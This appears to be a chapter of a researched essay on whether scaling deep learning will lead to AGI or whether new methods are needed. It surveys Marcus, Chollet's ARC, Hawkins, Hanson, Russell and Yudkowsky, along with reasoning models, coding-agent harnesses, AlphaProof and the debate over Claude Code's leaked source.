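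Marcus also answered Sutton's history of AI, arguing that its examples, such as games and speech recognition, were closed domains with a limited range of possibilities, while common sense is open-ended. He cited the Apollo 13 mission, where people had to fix an air filter problem on a damaged spacecraft while the astronauts were running out of air. He thought no number of practice games would prepare a system for a one-off problem like that.

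### Four steps towards robust AI

Marcus wanted researchers to begin with hybrid architectures, in which a neural network learns from data and a symbolic component represents and manipulates abstractions. Several well-known systems were already hybrids. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo combined neural networks that judged positions with an explicit search through a tree of possible moves. Google Search combined neural networks with a database of facts. OpenAI's system for solving a Rubik's cube used a conventional algorithm to find the moves and a neural network to carry them out, though OpenAI never called it a hybrid.

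The next step was to build up a large store of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal. For example, if a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape, whatever the bottle's colour, shape or size. Marcus expected systems to learn most facts of this sort, but he thought they should start with built-in frameworks for time, space and causality, because more knowledge at the outset makes the rest easier to learn. The main precedent was CYC, a project Doug Lenat launched in 1984 to write down common sense in logical form. It took up thousands of person-years, and Marcus conceded that most people who knew of it regarded it as a failure.

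The third element was reasoning, which lets a system that knows all humans are mortal infer that Plato and Aristotle are mortal without storing each fact separately. Marcus's best example was CYC, which could draw sophisticated conclusions about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* from what each character knew and intended at each moment, but only after people had translated the plot into logic by hand.

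The last step was to get systems to build what Marcus called cognitive models, records of a particular situation that change as new information arrives. Someone who hears about an empty bookshelf, then two books placed on it, then one more, ends up picturing a shelf with three books.

Together, these parts suggest how such a system would answer the dry-cleaning question. A neural network would identify the things and events in the sentences. The symbolic component would record that the clothes were left at the dry cleaner's yesterday and that nobody has collected them. It would then apply the general rule that things stay where people leave them until somebody moves them, and infer that the clothes are still there. If the next sentence mentioned that a neighbour had fetched them, the system would change the location and leave the rest of the record unchanged. For the frog question, it would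 need only a counter that goes from six to four to seven.

The appeal of this procedure is that it doesn't depend on how often people write about dry cleaning, and would work equally well for a harp left with a restorer. But the first step is to turn ordinary sentences into the right records, and in 2020 nobody could make a machine do this for any subject that came up. Marcus acknowledged that the process was "in no way yet automated". This step also requires much of what people mean by understanding language, so the network might have to be very capable before it could give the symbolic component usable records.

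Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had proposed a similar plan in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. The plan was to start with frameworks for time, space, causality, objects and people, add powerful reasoning, connect these to perception and language, use the result to build models of the world, and finally build a human-inspired learning system. OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach with GPT-2, starting with learning and seeing how much else would follow. GPT-2 came out after the book had gone to press, but Marcus saw no reason to change the plan.

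Marcus wanted to keep deep learning but supplement it, and to move research effort away from ever larger word predictors. "Nothing requires us to abandon deep learning," he wrote in 2020. Two years earlier he had compared it to a power screwdriver, a useful tool in a workshop that also needs hammers and pliers. He thought larger networks and better training would fall short without a different kind of component. He predicted that within a few years many people would wonder why deep learning had tried for so long to manage largely without symbols.

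He also said that if a neural network succeeded and its parts turned out to correspond to variables, bindings and operations, that would be a victory for symbol manipulation as well as for neural networks, whatever the designers had intended. If none of its parts did, symbol manipulation would have lost. The criterion is fair, but it makes the forecast very hard to score, because somebody has to find out how a successful system works inside before the question can be settled.

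### Chollet's test and DARPA's third wave

François Chollet, a Google researcher who created the deep learning library Keras, reached a similar diagnosis by asking what a test of intelligence should measure. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. By this definition, high skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can achieve it by training a system on more data.

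Chollet's extreme case was a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by finding the closest match. With unlimited examples, such a table could master any video game, but it could barely generalise, and more examples would not change that. Chollet thought current deep learning systems were conceptually similar. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

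This argument is harder for defenders of scaling to answer than a list of silly mistakes. The next model may not make those mistakes, but if Chollet was right, its better score might show only that its training data contained more examples of the same kinds of problems.

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles, to measure the ability he cared about. Each puzzle gives about three examples of a coloured grid before and after some transformation, followed by a new grid to transform. The solver might have to complete a symmetrical pattern or extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle. Every puzzle is different, and Chollet kept 200 private so that developers could not prepare for them. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle. As far as Chollet knew, no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, could make progress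 on the test.

He expected progress to come from program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits a few examples. In his sketch, developers design a small language of operations on grids, with basic ideas about objects, counting and geometry built in. For each puzzle, the system generates programs in this language that turn the example inputs into the example outputs, ranks them by simplicity or by a learned estimate of how likely they are, and tries the best three on the new grid. With a learned ranking, this would be the kind of symbolic hybrid Marcus had in mind.

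Chollet called his claims about what an ARC solver would mean "highly speculative", and accepted that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise more strongly. He also gave the new-paradigm side a fixed test that a later network could pass or fail, which that side had usually lacked. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that reasoning models have since come close to saturating the original puzzles.

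The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, also expected a change of method. In September 2018 it announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years, and placed it in a history of three waves (DARPA, 2018). Handcrafted rules dominated from the 1960s, and statistical learning from large amounts of data followed from the 1990s. A third wave would bring "contextual adaptation", meaning machines that could recognise new situations and adjust to them. The agency's director, Steven Walker, came close to Marcus's complaint about data when he said that existing systems needed training for every eventuality, which was costly and "ultimately impossible".

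The third wave was a vague forecast. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* describes systems that acquire knowledge through "generative contextual and explanatory models", a phrase that could cover Marcus's cognitive models and many other approaches. The announcement did not commit the agency to symbols or to a date. DARPA also hedged its spending, since the $2 billion included existing programmes. In DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare*, DARPA official Highnam lists three aims for AI Next, two of which were to make second-wave systems more robust and to apply them aggressively to new uses.

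### The reply that failures shrink with size

Supporters of scaling had an obvious answer to Marcus in GPT-3. If GPT-2 had failed because its design lacked something essential, a model of much the same design should also fail, however large it was. But when people with access to GPT-3 tried the examples from one of Marcus's critiques of GPT-2, it handled them well. Branwen tested them more thoroughly and got the same result. On their view, Marcus had mistaken the limits of a small model for limits of the method.

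That August, Marcus and Davis (2020) replied in MIT Technology Review that the old problems remained. When asked where the clothes were, GPT-3 had answered, "I have a lot of clothes." In another test, its continuation had a lawyer wear a bathing suit to court, apparently because the prompt had mentioned that the bathing suit was clean. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* gives the results of all 157 tests. OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access to the model, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests. He ran nearly all of them at two settings, one that always produces the most probable continuation and one that allows some variation.

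Neither set of trials could settle the dispute. A language model can continue the same prompt in many ways, so a single answer shows that it can get a question right or wrong, but not how often. Marcus argued that models would keep failing unpredictably, while advocates of scaling argued that failures would become rarer as models grew, so a mix of successes and failures was consistent with both positions. A proper comparison would have put the same large set of unfamiliar questions to models of several sizes and measured how fast the error rate fell. By saying "forever," Marcus committed himself to the view that the error rate would level off while the models were still far too unreliable to trust.

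On 10 March 2022, just after the cut-off, Marcus restated his position in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for Nautilus. He later told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. He objected that the scaling laws, by then published, measure word prediction rather than comprehension, and that they are observations that might stop holding. He thought this might already be happening, because research at DeepMind and elsewhere on models larger than GPT-3 had found that scaling was starting to falter on measures such as truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

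The Nautilus essay gives four reasons to prefer hybrids: much of the world's knowledge already exists in symbolic form, deep learning still struggled with arithmetic, symbols were better suited to complex reasoning, and nobody could see why a neural network made its decisions. Marcus also had new evidence from the NetHack Challenge, a competition to play a 1987 dungeon game that generates a new dungeon every time. In December 2021 a purely symbolic program had beaten the best deep learning entries by a score of three to one. Marcus suspected that the changing dungeons had rewarded reasoning and made memorised moves useless. The result was striking for symbolic methods, but the winner contained no neural network, so it did little to show that symbols and neural networks should be combined.

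## The case for brain-inspired methods or insights not yet found

Marcus and Chollet could describe the component they wanted to add to deep learning. Other writers who thought deep learning would fall short looked to the brain for a better design, proposed copying brains outright, listed discoveries that researchers still had to make, or expected a discovery that nobody could describe in advance. They disagreed about timing at least as much as about method.

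### One algorithm for the whole cortex

Jeff Hawkins invented the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, before founding Numenta, a company that studies the brain to build intelligent machines. His book *A Thousand Brains* (2021) has a chapter titled "Why There Is No 'I' in AI". Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, and he attributes this ability to the neocortex, a folded sheet that makes up about three-quarters of the human brain. Its circuitry looks much the same in the regions that handle sight, touch and language. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle had concluded from this that every region runs the same algorithm, and Hawkins set out to find it.

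The cortex is a sheet of about 150,000 columns, each roughly the size of a grain of rice and containing about 100,000 neurons. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Jeff Hawkins* (2021), Hawkins said that each column is a complete modelling system, so knowledge of a coffee cup is stored in thousands of separate models. Most neuroscientists pictured the cortex as building a single model of the world.

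Hawkins also uses the cup to explain how a column works. When people run a finger over a cup, they expect one sensation at the rim and another at the base, and they notice at once if something feels wrong. To predict these sensations, the brain needs to know where the fingertip is in relation to the cup. That requires a set of coordinates attached to the cup, which Hawkins calls a reference frame. Grid cells, which are neurons in an older part of the brain, do something similar when they track where an animal is in its surroundings. *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* (Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) proposed that every cortical column contains cells of this kind.

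As the finger moves, the column updates its position in the reference frame and predicts what the finger will feel there. If the prediction is wrong, the column corrects its model. A single touch could match many objects, so the columns share their predictions over long-range connections until they converge on one object, a process Hawkins calls voting. He thought people use the same mechanism for mathematics and politics, moving through ideas much as a finger moves over a cup.

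Hawkins thought an intelligent machine would have to learn by moving and seeing what changed, as people learn the layout of a house by walking through it. This differs from learning by predicting stored text. He also counted virtual movement, such as a program following links on the internet, which makes the requirement much looser than it first appears.

Hawkins did not expect a long wait. "We know enough to build this," he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, and he thought that, optimistically, the remaining engineering might take a few years. In 2019 he had said that machines with human-like intelligence could arrive in less than 20 years if AI researchers adopted his ideas. He expected such machines to change the world at least as much as computers had in the previous century. He thought they would have no desires unless somebody built them in, because a model of the world, like a map, has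 no goals of its own.

He was much more confident than the evidence justified. Hawkins and colleagues open their paper by calling the workings of the neocortex a mystery. They propose that grid cells exist in every column of the neocortex, but write that recent evidence suggests only that similar cells "may also be present" there. Even a correct theory of the cortex would describe one way to build intelligence without showing whether there are others.

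Part of Hawkins's theory also supports the case for scaling. If the cortex achieves so much by repeating one learning algorithm, intelligence may not need a collection of specialised parts. Branwen cites Hawkins on this point in *The Scaling Hypothesis* to explain how one design could be applied almost everywhere and then enlarged. Both expected a fairly simple learning system to become intelligent at a large enough size, but they disagreed about whether anyone had found the right one. ChatGPT did not later change Hawkins's mind. He said in Jiemian News' *'AI will not destroy humanity'* that recent advances seemed impressive only because AI had made so little progress for many years.

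### How closely DeepMind meant to follow the brain

DeepMind also studied the brain, and Branwen's weak scaling hypothesis describes what it hoped to gain. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says the laboratory had spent a decade reproducing individual brain functions, such as exploration and long-term memory, and would need "another decade or two" to finish. In Branwen's account, DeepMind expected few surprises before the final assembly. It could work towards an artificial rat first, because all animals solve much the same basic problems and a human-level system would mostly be a bigger version of the rat. Branwen used this account to explain why DeepMind, which had Google's money and far more staff than OpenAI, had not built GPT-3.

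DeepMind's own statements were more modest. *AI and Neuroscience* (Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, 2017), a post on the company's website, attributes recent progress partly to neuroscience, which it describes as often overlooked, alongside new statistical methods and faster computers. The post gives two reasons to study the brain. Doing so can suggest new algorithms and designs, and can help validate existing ones, since an algorithm that turns out to mimic something the brain does may be on the right track. A laboratory could accept both reasons without planning to reproduce the brain module by module.

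The longer version of the argument, *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), says that a better understanding of brains "could play a vital role" in building intelligent machines. It treats resemblance to biology as a guide, not a strict requirement. One of its examples is the DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games by storing its past experiences and training on them again later, which the paper connects to the way the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, replays recent events. The rest of the system was a fairly ordinary neural network trained by reinforcement learning. But the paper also lists abilities in which machines lagged behind people, including learning from few examples, transferring knowledge to new settings and planning by imagining outcomes, and a reader could easily take these for modules still to be built.

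Some of DeepMind's work pointed away from a module-by-module plan. Matthew Botvinick, who led neuroscience research there, was surprised to find that networks with memory learned how to learn when he trained them by reinforcement on a series of related tasks. The result did not depend on the network's design, and in a remark that Branwen quotes, he called it "something that just happens". In his keynote abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), Botvinick described ideas moving from AI to neuroscience, with deep reinforcement learning supplying hypotheses about the brain. *Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver and three DeepMind colleagues, argued that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce perception, language and social intelligence without a separate theory of each. In December 2021, DeepMind also announced Gopher, a language model with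 280 billion parameters.

Branwen was right that DeepMind took neuroscience seriously and was slower than OpenAI to bet on one large model. But Branwen also attributed to DeepMind a doctrine of separate modules and a timetable of a decade or two, and DeepMind's published case commits it to neither. The weak scaling hypothesis is still useful as the name of a possible view, but a poor basis for scoring DeepMind's forecasts. Interest in brain-inspired methods continued after ChatGPT, and Botvinick and Hawkins co-wrote *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) with 25 others.

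### Copying a brain without understanding it

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a route that needed no theory of intelligence. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines a world run by "ems" (emulations), software copies of particular people's brains. To make one, engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, model how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the whole network on a very large computer. Hanson compared this to moving old software to a new machine. A programmer who makes the new machine imitate the old one can run the software without knowing how it works.

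Hanson expected emulations within about a century, and before ordinary software reached human level. He based the comparison partly on an informal poll in which he asked experienced AI researchers how far their subfields had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years. They typically said 5% to 10% of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

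The calculation assumes that progress continues at a steady pace and that researchers can judge how far away a goal is when nobody has reached it. Researchers reporting on separate subfields would also struggle to anticipate a single method that advanced many of them together, as deep learning was already doing in vision and speech when the book came out. Hanson's figures reasonably summarize how AI had felt to people who had worked in it for decades, but they are little help in predicting how a new or scaled-up method would perform.

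The future in *The Age of Em* starts late and then moves extremely fast. Once one em can do a job, its owner can make as many copies as there are computers to run them, so wages fall to roughly the cost of running an em. The economy doubles every month or so. Most ems descend from a few hundred of the most productive people, and many run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. Ordinary humans live on their investments. The era might last only a year or two, which a fast em would experience as a thousand years or more.

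Hawkins told the Lex Fridman Podcast that nobody would upload a mind within a hundred years, and perhaps not within a thousand, because it would require replicating the whole body as well as the brain. He and Hanson both took the brain as proof that intelligence is possible, but Hanson thought people could copy it long before they understood it, whereas Hawkins thought they were close to understanding it and might never manage a copy. If Hawkins was right, machines built on the brain's principles would arrive well before the first em, and Hanson's economy would never come about.

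### Breakthroughs that Russell could name

In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping control of very capable machines, Stuart Russell listed conceptual breakthroughs that he thought superhuman AI still needed. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, did not expect them to come from studying the brain.

Russell listed language and common sense first among the missing insights. A machine needs knowledge to understand what it reads, but the obvious way to acquire that knowledge is by reading, so researchers would have to find a way to start the process. Machines would also have to accumulate concepts and theories, as physicists did over centuries before they could design a gravitational-wave detector. Russell doubted that a system learning from raw data alone could replace that earlier knowledge.

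He also wanted machines to invent actions at higher levels of abstraction. A traveller plans in steps such as getting to the airport, and leaves the muscle movements until later. Programs could already plan in such steps if people supplied them, but could not discover a useful set for themselves. Finally, a machine would have to decide which considerations to give its limited computing time to. AlphaGo did this when it chose which lines of play to examine, but only for one kind of calculation in one game.

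Russell clearly rejected the scaling premise. He thought that faster hardware would not fill these gaps, since a computer running the wrong algorithm would only reach the wrong answer sooner. But his list names abilities more than methods, and a large network might acquire some of them in training without the conceptual breakthrough he expected, just as Branwen thought common sense would come from better prediction. Evidence that a model has an ability on Russell's list would therefore show that the ability was attainable, but not whether its developers had needed a new idea.

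Russell was reluctant to predict when superhuman AI would arrive because he thought a missing idea could turn up overnight, as one had in nuclear physics. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction that would make it possible. Russell guessed that superhuman AI would probably arrive within his children's lifetime, which he considered more cautious than the typical view among AI researchers. He and Christiano both concluded that work on safety should start early, Christiano because existing methods might be enough and Russell because nobody would see the decisive breakthrough coming.

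### Why a new method would upset the compute forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to study the dangers of advanced AI, took the argument about unpredictability further. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) attacked the practice of using the amount of computation in a brain to estimate when AGI will arrive. Much of the essay is an imaginary argument with people who had made such estimates, ending with Open Philanthropy, which had published Cotra's forecast.

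The roboticist Hans Moravec was his earliest example. In 1988 Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that a human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He predicted that supercomputers would match this around 2010 and expected strong AI at about the same time. The hardware forecast was excellent, as a supercomputer reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

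Yudkowsky explained the failure by dividing the problem into three parts:

1. How much computing power is available at each date.
2. How much people know at each date about building intelligent systems.
3. How much computing power an AGI requires at any given level of knowledge.

AGI becomes possible when the computing power available, which rises over time, meets the amount required, which falls as knowledge grows. Only the available computing power can be read off a graph, and someone who knows it perfectly but has no idea how much is required cannot say when AGI will become possible.

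Yudkowsky argued that the brain does not help predict when AGI will arrive, because a machine will use computation in a completely different way. He compared estimates based on the brain's computation to estimates based on its power consumption. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would infer that AGI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see the mistake because they know something about how brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains and future AGIs use computation, and Yudkowsky thought the comparison seemed informative only because of this ignorance.

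Cotra had allowed for better methods by assuming that the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested this assumption against the past. It implied that the techniques of 2006 could have reproduced any deep learning result of 2021 with roughly 50 times as much computation. But in 2006 nobody could train very deep networks properly, and extra computation was mostly of little use. The winning entry in the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models because its makers had no standard way to put the same effort into one better model. A new method can achieve what the old one could not with any realistic amount of computation, and assuming a steady rate of improvement misses this.

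He expected something similar to happen again. If AGI arrived in 2040, its makers would get there by "some route that you don't know how to take", and it might include a large component that was not a neural network. He mostly suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained the same way, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the performance one would expect of GPT-4.

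Yudkowsky still did not expect slow progress. He thought Cotra's median of about 2050 was too late, because new knowledge usually reduces the resources a task needs. He also allowed that AGI might come in 2025 by a route that some researchers already knew. He wrote that deep learning could be the last method before the end of the world only if the world ended too soon for anyone to develop a better one. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* notes that he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan an even bet on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Hanson and Russell thought pieces were missing and expected a long wait, whereas Yudkowsky thought the missing piece might turn up at any time or prove unnecessary.

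Yudkowsky complained both that the biological calculation gave almost no information about dates and that 2050 was too late. He admitted that these complaints were awkward to combine, since it is hard to see how anyone can know that an uninformative forecast errs on the late side. He answered that he judged 2050 too late based on his own, quite different model of the world. He gave many reasons for rejecting the calculation but said much less about how he had arrived at his own expectations.

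Defenders of Cotra's forecast answered that she had never assumed deep learning would be the route. Her report estimated when one route would become affordable. By then, somebody would probably have built transformative AI either that way or by a cheaper method, so a new paradigm would bring the date forward without making the calculation useless. She expected her model to overstate the chances of transformative AI in the very short term, when data or testing might hold developers back, and to understate them in the long term, when researchers might well have found an entirely different route.

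This reply works only if the expensive method can eventually produce AGI, because otherwise its cost sets no limit on anything. Yudkowsky thought the exact GPT design probably never could. His opponents, who did not defend the exact design, thought something not far from it would be a strong contender, given enormous amounts of compute and decades of further innovation. The disagreement was therefore about whether the known method would eventually work with many adjustments, which is close to the border between ordinary improvements and missing modules on the ladder of views.

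They also disputed his confidence that a new method would take over. Deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and they suspected that earlier methods had come and gone so often because none of them worked very well. They were also more impressed than he was by Moravec's 1988 prediction that strong AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. They thought it compared well with the common assumption that strong AI was not remotely close, especially if Yudkowsky was right that AGI might come soon.

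Both sides could claim some support from Astral Codex Ten's later *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* It concluded that most of the assumptions that the report's contemporaries challenged had proved correct, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. Yudkowsky's claim about method is harder to assess because it depended on the date. The later AGI came, the surer he was that it would use something new, so an early arrival by familiar means would not contradict him. His remark about GPT-4 is a firmer prediction, but it applies only to a model with unchanged design and training.

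### Stories that needed no breakthrough

*AI 2041* (2021) combines the scaling premise with the belief that something is missing. The novelist Chen Qiufan wrote ten stories set in 2041, and Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, followed each with an essay on its technology. Lee chose technologies that already existed or that he thought likely to mature within 20 years.

The stories mostly extend techniques that researchers already had. In "The Golden Elephant", an insurer in Mumbai uses deep learning to keep a family's premiums low, and the system starts steering the daughter away from a boy of lower caste because the relationship predicts higher costs, though nobody programmed it to be prejudiced. In "The Holy Driver", self-driving cars are common but still need people to take over remotely in emergencies. "Twin Sparrows" gives two orphaned brothers AI companions that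 talk to them, teach them and adapt to their different personalities.

In the essay that follows "Twin Sparrows", Lee imagines a distant successor to GPT-3 called GPT-23. It has read every word ever written, watched every video ever made and built its own model of the world. People can draw on all of humanity's knowledge by asking it the right questions. On its own, this prediction is about as strong as any that advocates of scaling were making in 2021.

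Yet Lee did not expect AGI by 2041. He thought researchers had made little progress on creativity, strategic thinking, reasoning, emotions and consciousness, and that these might require a dozen more breakthroughs as large as deep learning. The field had produced only one in more than 60 years. At that rate, AGI would be more than 700 years away. Lee did not claim this, and the count depends heavily on what qualifies as a breakthrough. The count also assumes that the missing abilities need separate discoveries. Lee's own GPT-23 makes that doubtful, because it is hard to see how a system could learn a working model of the world from everything people have recorded without making much progress on reasoning.

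## Whether reasoning models and tool use count as scaling or as a new paradigm

Lee counted one breakthrough in more than 60 years, which leaves open what would count as a second. Between GPT-3 and the end of 2025, developers trained language models to work through problems at length, connected them to other software and, in a few cases, paired them with engines for logic or planning. Marcus regards several of these changes as the symbolic hybrids he had called for, while people who build the systems tend to see them as ordinary engineering around a better network. Much of each premise's record depends on which view is right.

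### Reasoning models

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary pretrained language model. Developers then give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The model writes intermediate steps and a final answer, usually many times for the same problem. The program marks each attempt, and reinforcement learning makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

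The Chinese company DeepSeek published its version of the method with its R1 model in January 2025. This version scores each attempt against the others at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Training then raises the probability of everything in a right attempt with a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and lowers the probability of everything in a wrong one with a weight of about 0.6. If all 16 attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem. Nobody has to write rules for reasoning. Habits such as rechecking a result become more common because they lead to right answers more often.

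A model makes one pass through its network for each token it generates, and each pass can draw on the earlier tokens, so a longer chain of steps uses more inference compute to reach an answer.

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) argued that reasoning models borrow from classical symbolic AI when they search, try several solutions and combine the results. He admitted that most companies disclose little about how their models work, so he may be right about some of them. His description doesn't fit R1 well, because R1's corrections and second attempts are text that the network itself produces. DeepSeek reported that it had tried an explicit tree search, like AlphaGo's, but couldn't get it to work at scale. The clearly symbolic part of the method is the checking program, which is used during training but not when R1 answers a user.

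### Code interpreters and harnesses

A code interpreter lets a language model run programs. When the model writes a Python program, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text the model continues from. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* gives an early example, the Program-Aided Language model. It used a language model to turn a question into Python, ran the code, and used a language model again to put the result into words.

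The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows why it helps to let models write and run code. A player moves a stack of rings between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger ring on a smaller one. Eight rings take at least 255 moves. When researchers at Apple made models write out the moves without using code, the models failed at about this size. But a program of a few lines solves the puzzle for any number of rings, and other researchers got much better results by letting models write one. Marcus noticed something similar with crosswords. ChatGPT, apparently working without an interpreter, drew a grid in which a word it gave as REACT read RCRCT, while o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that could run code, built correct grids quickly.

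A coding agent uses tools repeatedly. According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), people now mostly use the word "agent" only for systems in which the model decides which actions to take and in what order. If a programmer fixes the sequence beforehand, the system is a workflow. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model.

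The harness sends the model a task, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model might respond with a request to open a file. The harness checks that the user permits this, opens the file, adds its contents to the conversation and sends everything back. The model might then request an edit, then a test run, and the loop continues until it stops requesting tools. In the prototype described in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), the whole loop takes 18 lines of code.

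### AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and Cicero

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, announced in January 2024, solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A symbolic engine applies the rules of geometry to the facts in the problem and derives everything it can. If this doesn't produce a proof, a language model proposes an addition to the diagram, and the engine runs again. To prove that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, for instance, it helps to mark the midpoint of the base, which splits the figure into two matching triangles. DeepMind trained the language model on artificial problems and proofs generated by the symbolic engine.

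AlphaProof followed in July 2024. Its network proposes steps in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and searches for a sequence that works. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. DeepMind trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for proofs that Lean accepted. Together, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry reached silver-medal standard at that year's Olympiad. Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, praised both as hybrids, and DeepMind had described AlphaGeometry as "neuro-symbolic". But he complained of "a kind of cheat", because people had translated the contest problems into formal language by hand.

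Meta's Cicero (2022) played Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private before they all reveal their moves at once. Its planner used the board and the conversation to predict each player's likely moves, then chose moves for Cicero and others to suggest to its partner. A language model, fine-tuned on messages from about 40,000 online games, wrote a message to fit the plan. Filters discarded messages that made no sense or contradicted the plan. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. The planner also relied on neural networks, but engineers had designed the search, the filters and the connection between planning and language.

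### Marcus's claim of vindication

Marcus's 2025 essay relied on a definition from Chollet, who had written that combining a language model with a code interpreter was obviously neurosymbolic, and that AlphaGo was too. By this definition, OpenAI had been building symbolic hybrids since it added a code interpreter to ChatGPT in 2023.

Marcus said that results from Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sealed the case. According to Scientific American, Grok 4 scored 25.4% alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, 38.6% with tools, and 44.4% in a version that runs several agents. Marcus took the improvement from tools as evidence for symbolic AI, and a flattening curve for the model alone as evidence against scaling. But the tools included web search as well as code, and looking up an obscure fact is not symbolic reasoning. Running several agents also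 used more inference compute. The scores show that a model alone was not the best system available, but not how much of the difference came from symbols.

In April 2026 Marcus made the bolder claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. Anthropic had released it in early 2025, within the scoring period, and a packaging mistake made its source code public on 31 March 2026. Marcus's *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* describes a "3,167 line kernel" called print.ts, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, which he considered "straight out of classical symbolic AI". He thought the first part of his 2020 programme had "already come to pass" and the other three would follow.

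### Where Claude Code's decisions are made

*The Snake That Ate Itself*, a scathing essay on Claude Code's engineering, gives the same figures but applies them to a single function inside print.ts. According to the essay, this function runs the agent and also handles interruptions, usage limits, logging in to Amazon's cloud, loading plugins and switching models. Much of this is routine in software that has nothing to do with AI. Two other readings of the leaked code, 0xlumos's *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* and bits-bytes-nn's *Claude Code Exposed* (2026), place the main loop in a different file, query.ts. According to 0xlumos, that loop has 11 possible exit conditions, and it repeats if none applies and the model has asked for a tool.

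The symbolic code therefore mostly determines whether an action is allowed and how it is carried out, while the model determines which action to try. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1.6% of Claude Code's codebase is AI decision logic. This figure is weaker support for Marcus than it seems, because it compares one kind of ordinary code with another and leaves out the parameters of the model, which runs on Anthropic's servers.

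Much smaller harnesses give a better idea of what the extra code contributes. Mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines and one tool, a command line. Barbaste and colleagues found that its reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems, were in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times larger. They cautioned that developers had reported these scores themselves, using different models at different times. The SWE-bench team uses this harness to compare models because it adds so little to them.

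Better models have greatly improved results even with a simple setup. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of the same problems in late 2024 using only a command line and a text editor, the best result at the time. In a later test by Vals AI, also designed to measure the model more than the harness, Claude Opus 5 solved between 90% and 100% at every level of difficulty. The two setups may not match exactly, and newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training. Even so, the branches in print.ts cannot account for most of this improvement.

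Tools still improve a model's performance. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Anthropic raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6% by letting it write code to filter its search results. Anthropic describes this as moving a decision from the harness to the model, since a programmer would otherwise have had to write the filters. Its engineers had also added a harness step that cleared an agent's context, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it was running out of context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so Anthropic found that the step was no longer useful.

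Marcus had asked for something more ambitious in 2020, with reasoning built around structured knowledge and explicit models of a situation. Claude Code's developers considered structured knowledge and decided against it. Boris Cherny, its lead engineer, said in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a May 2025 podcast interview, that he would once have favoured knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of labelled links, but now thought "everything is the model". His team had also tried indexing a user's code for Claude to consult. They got better results by letting the model search the files itself, though Cherny admitted this judgement rested mostly on "vibes".

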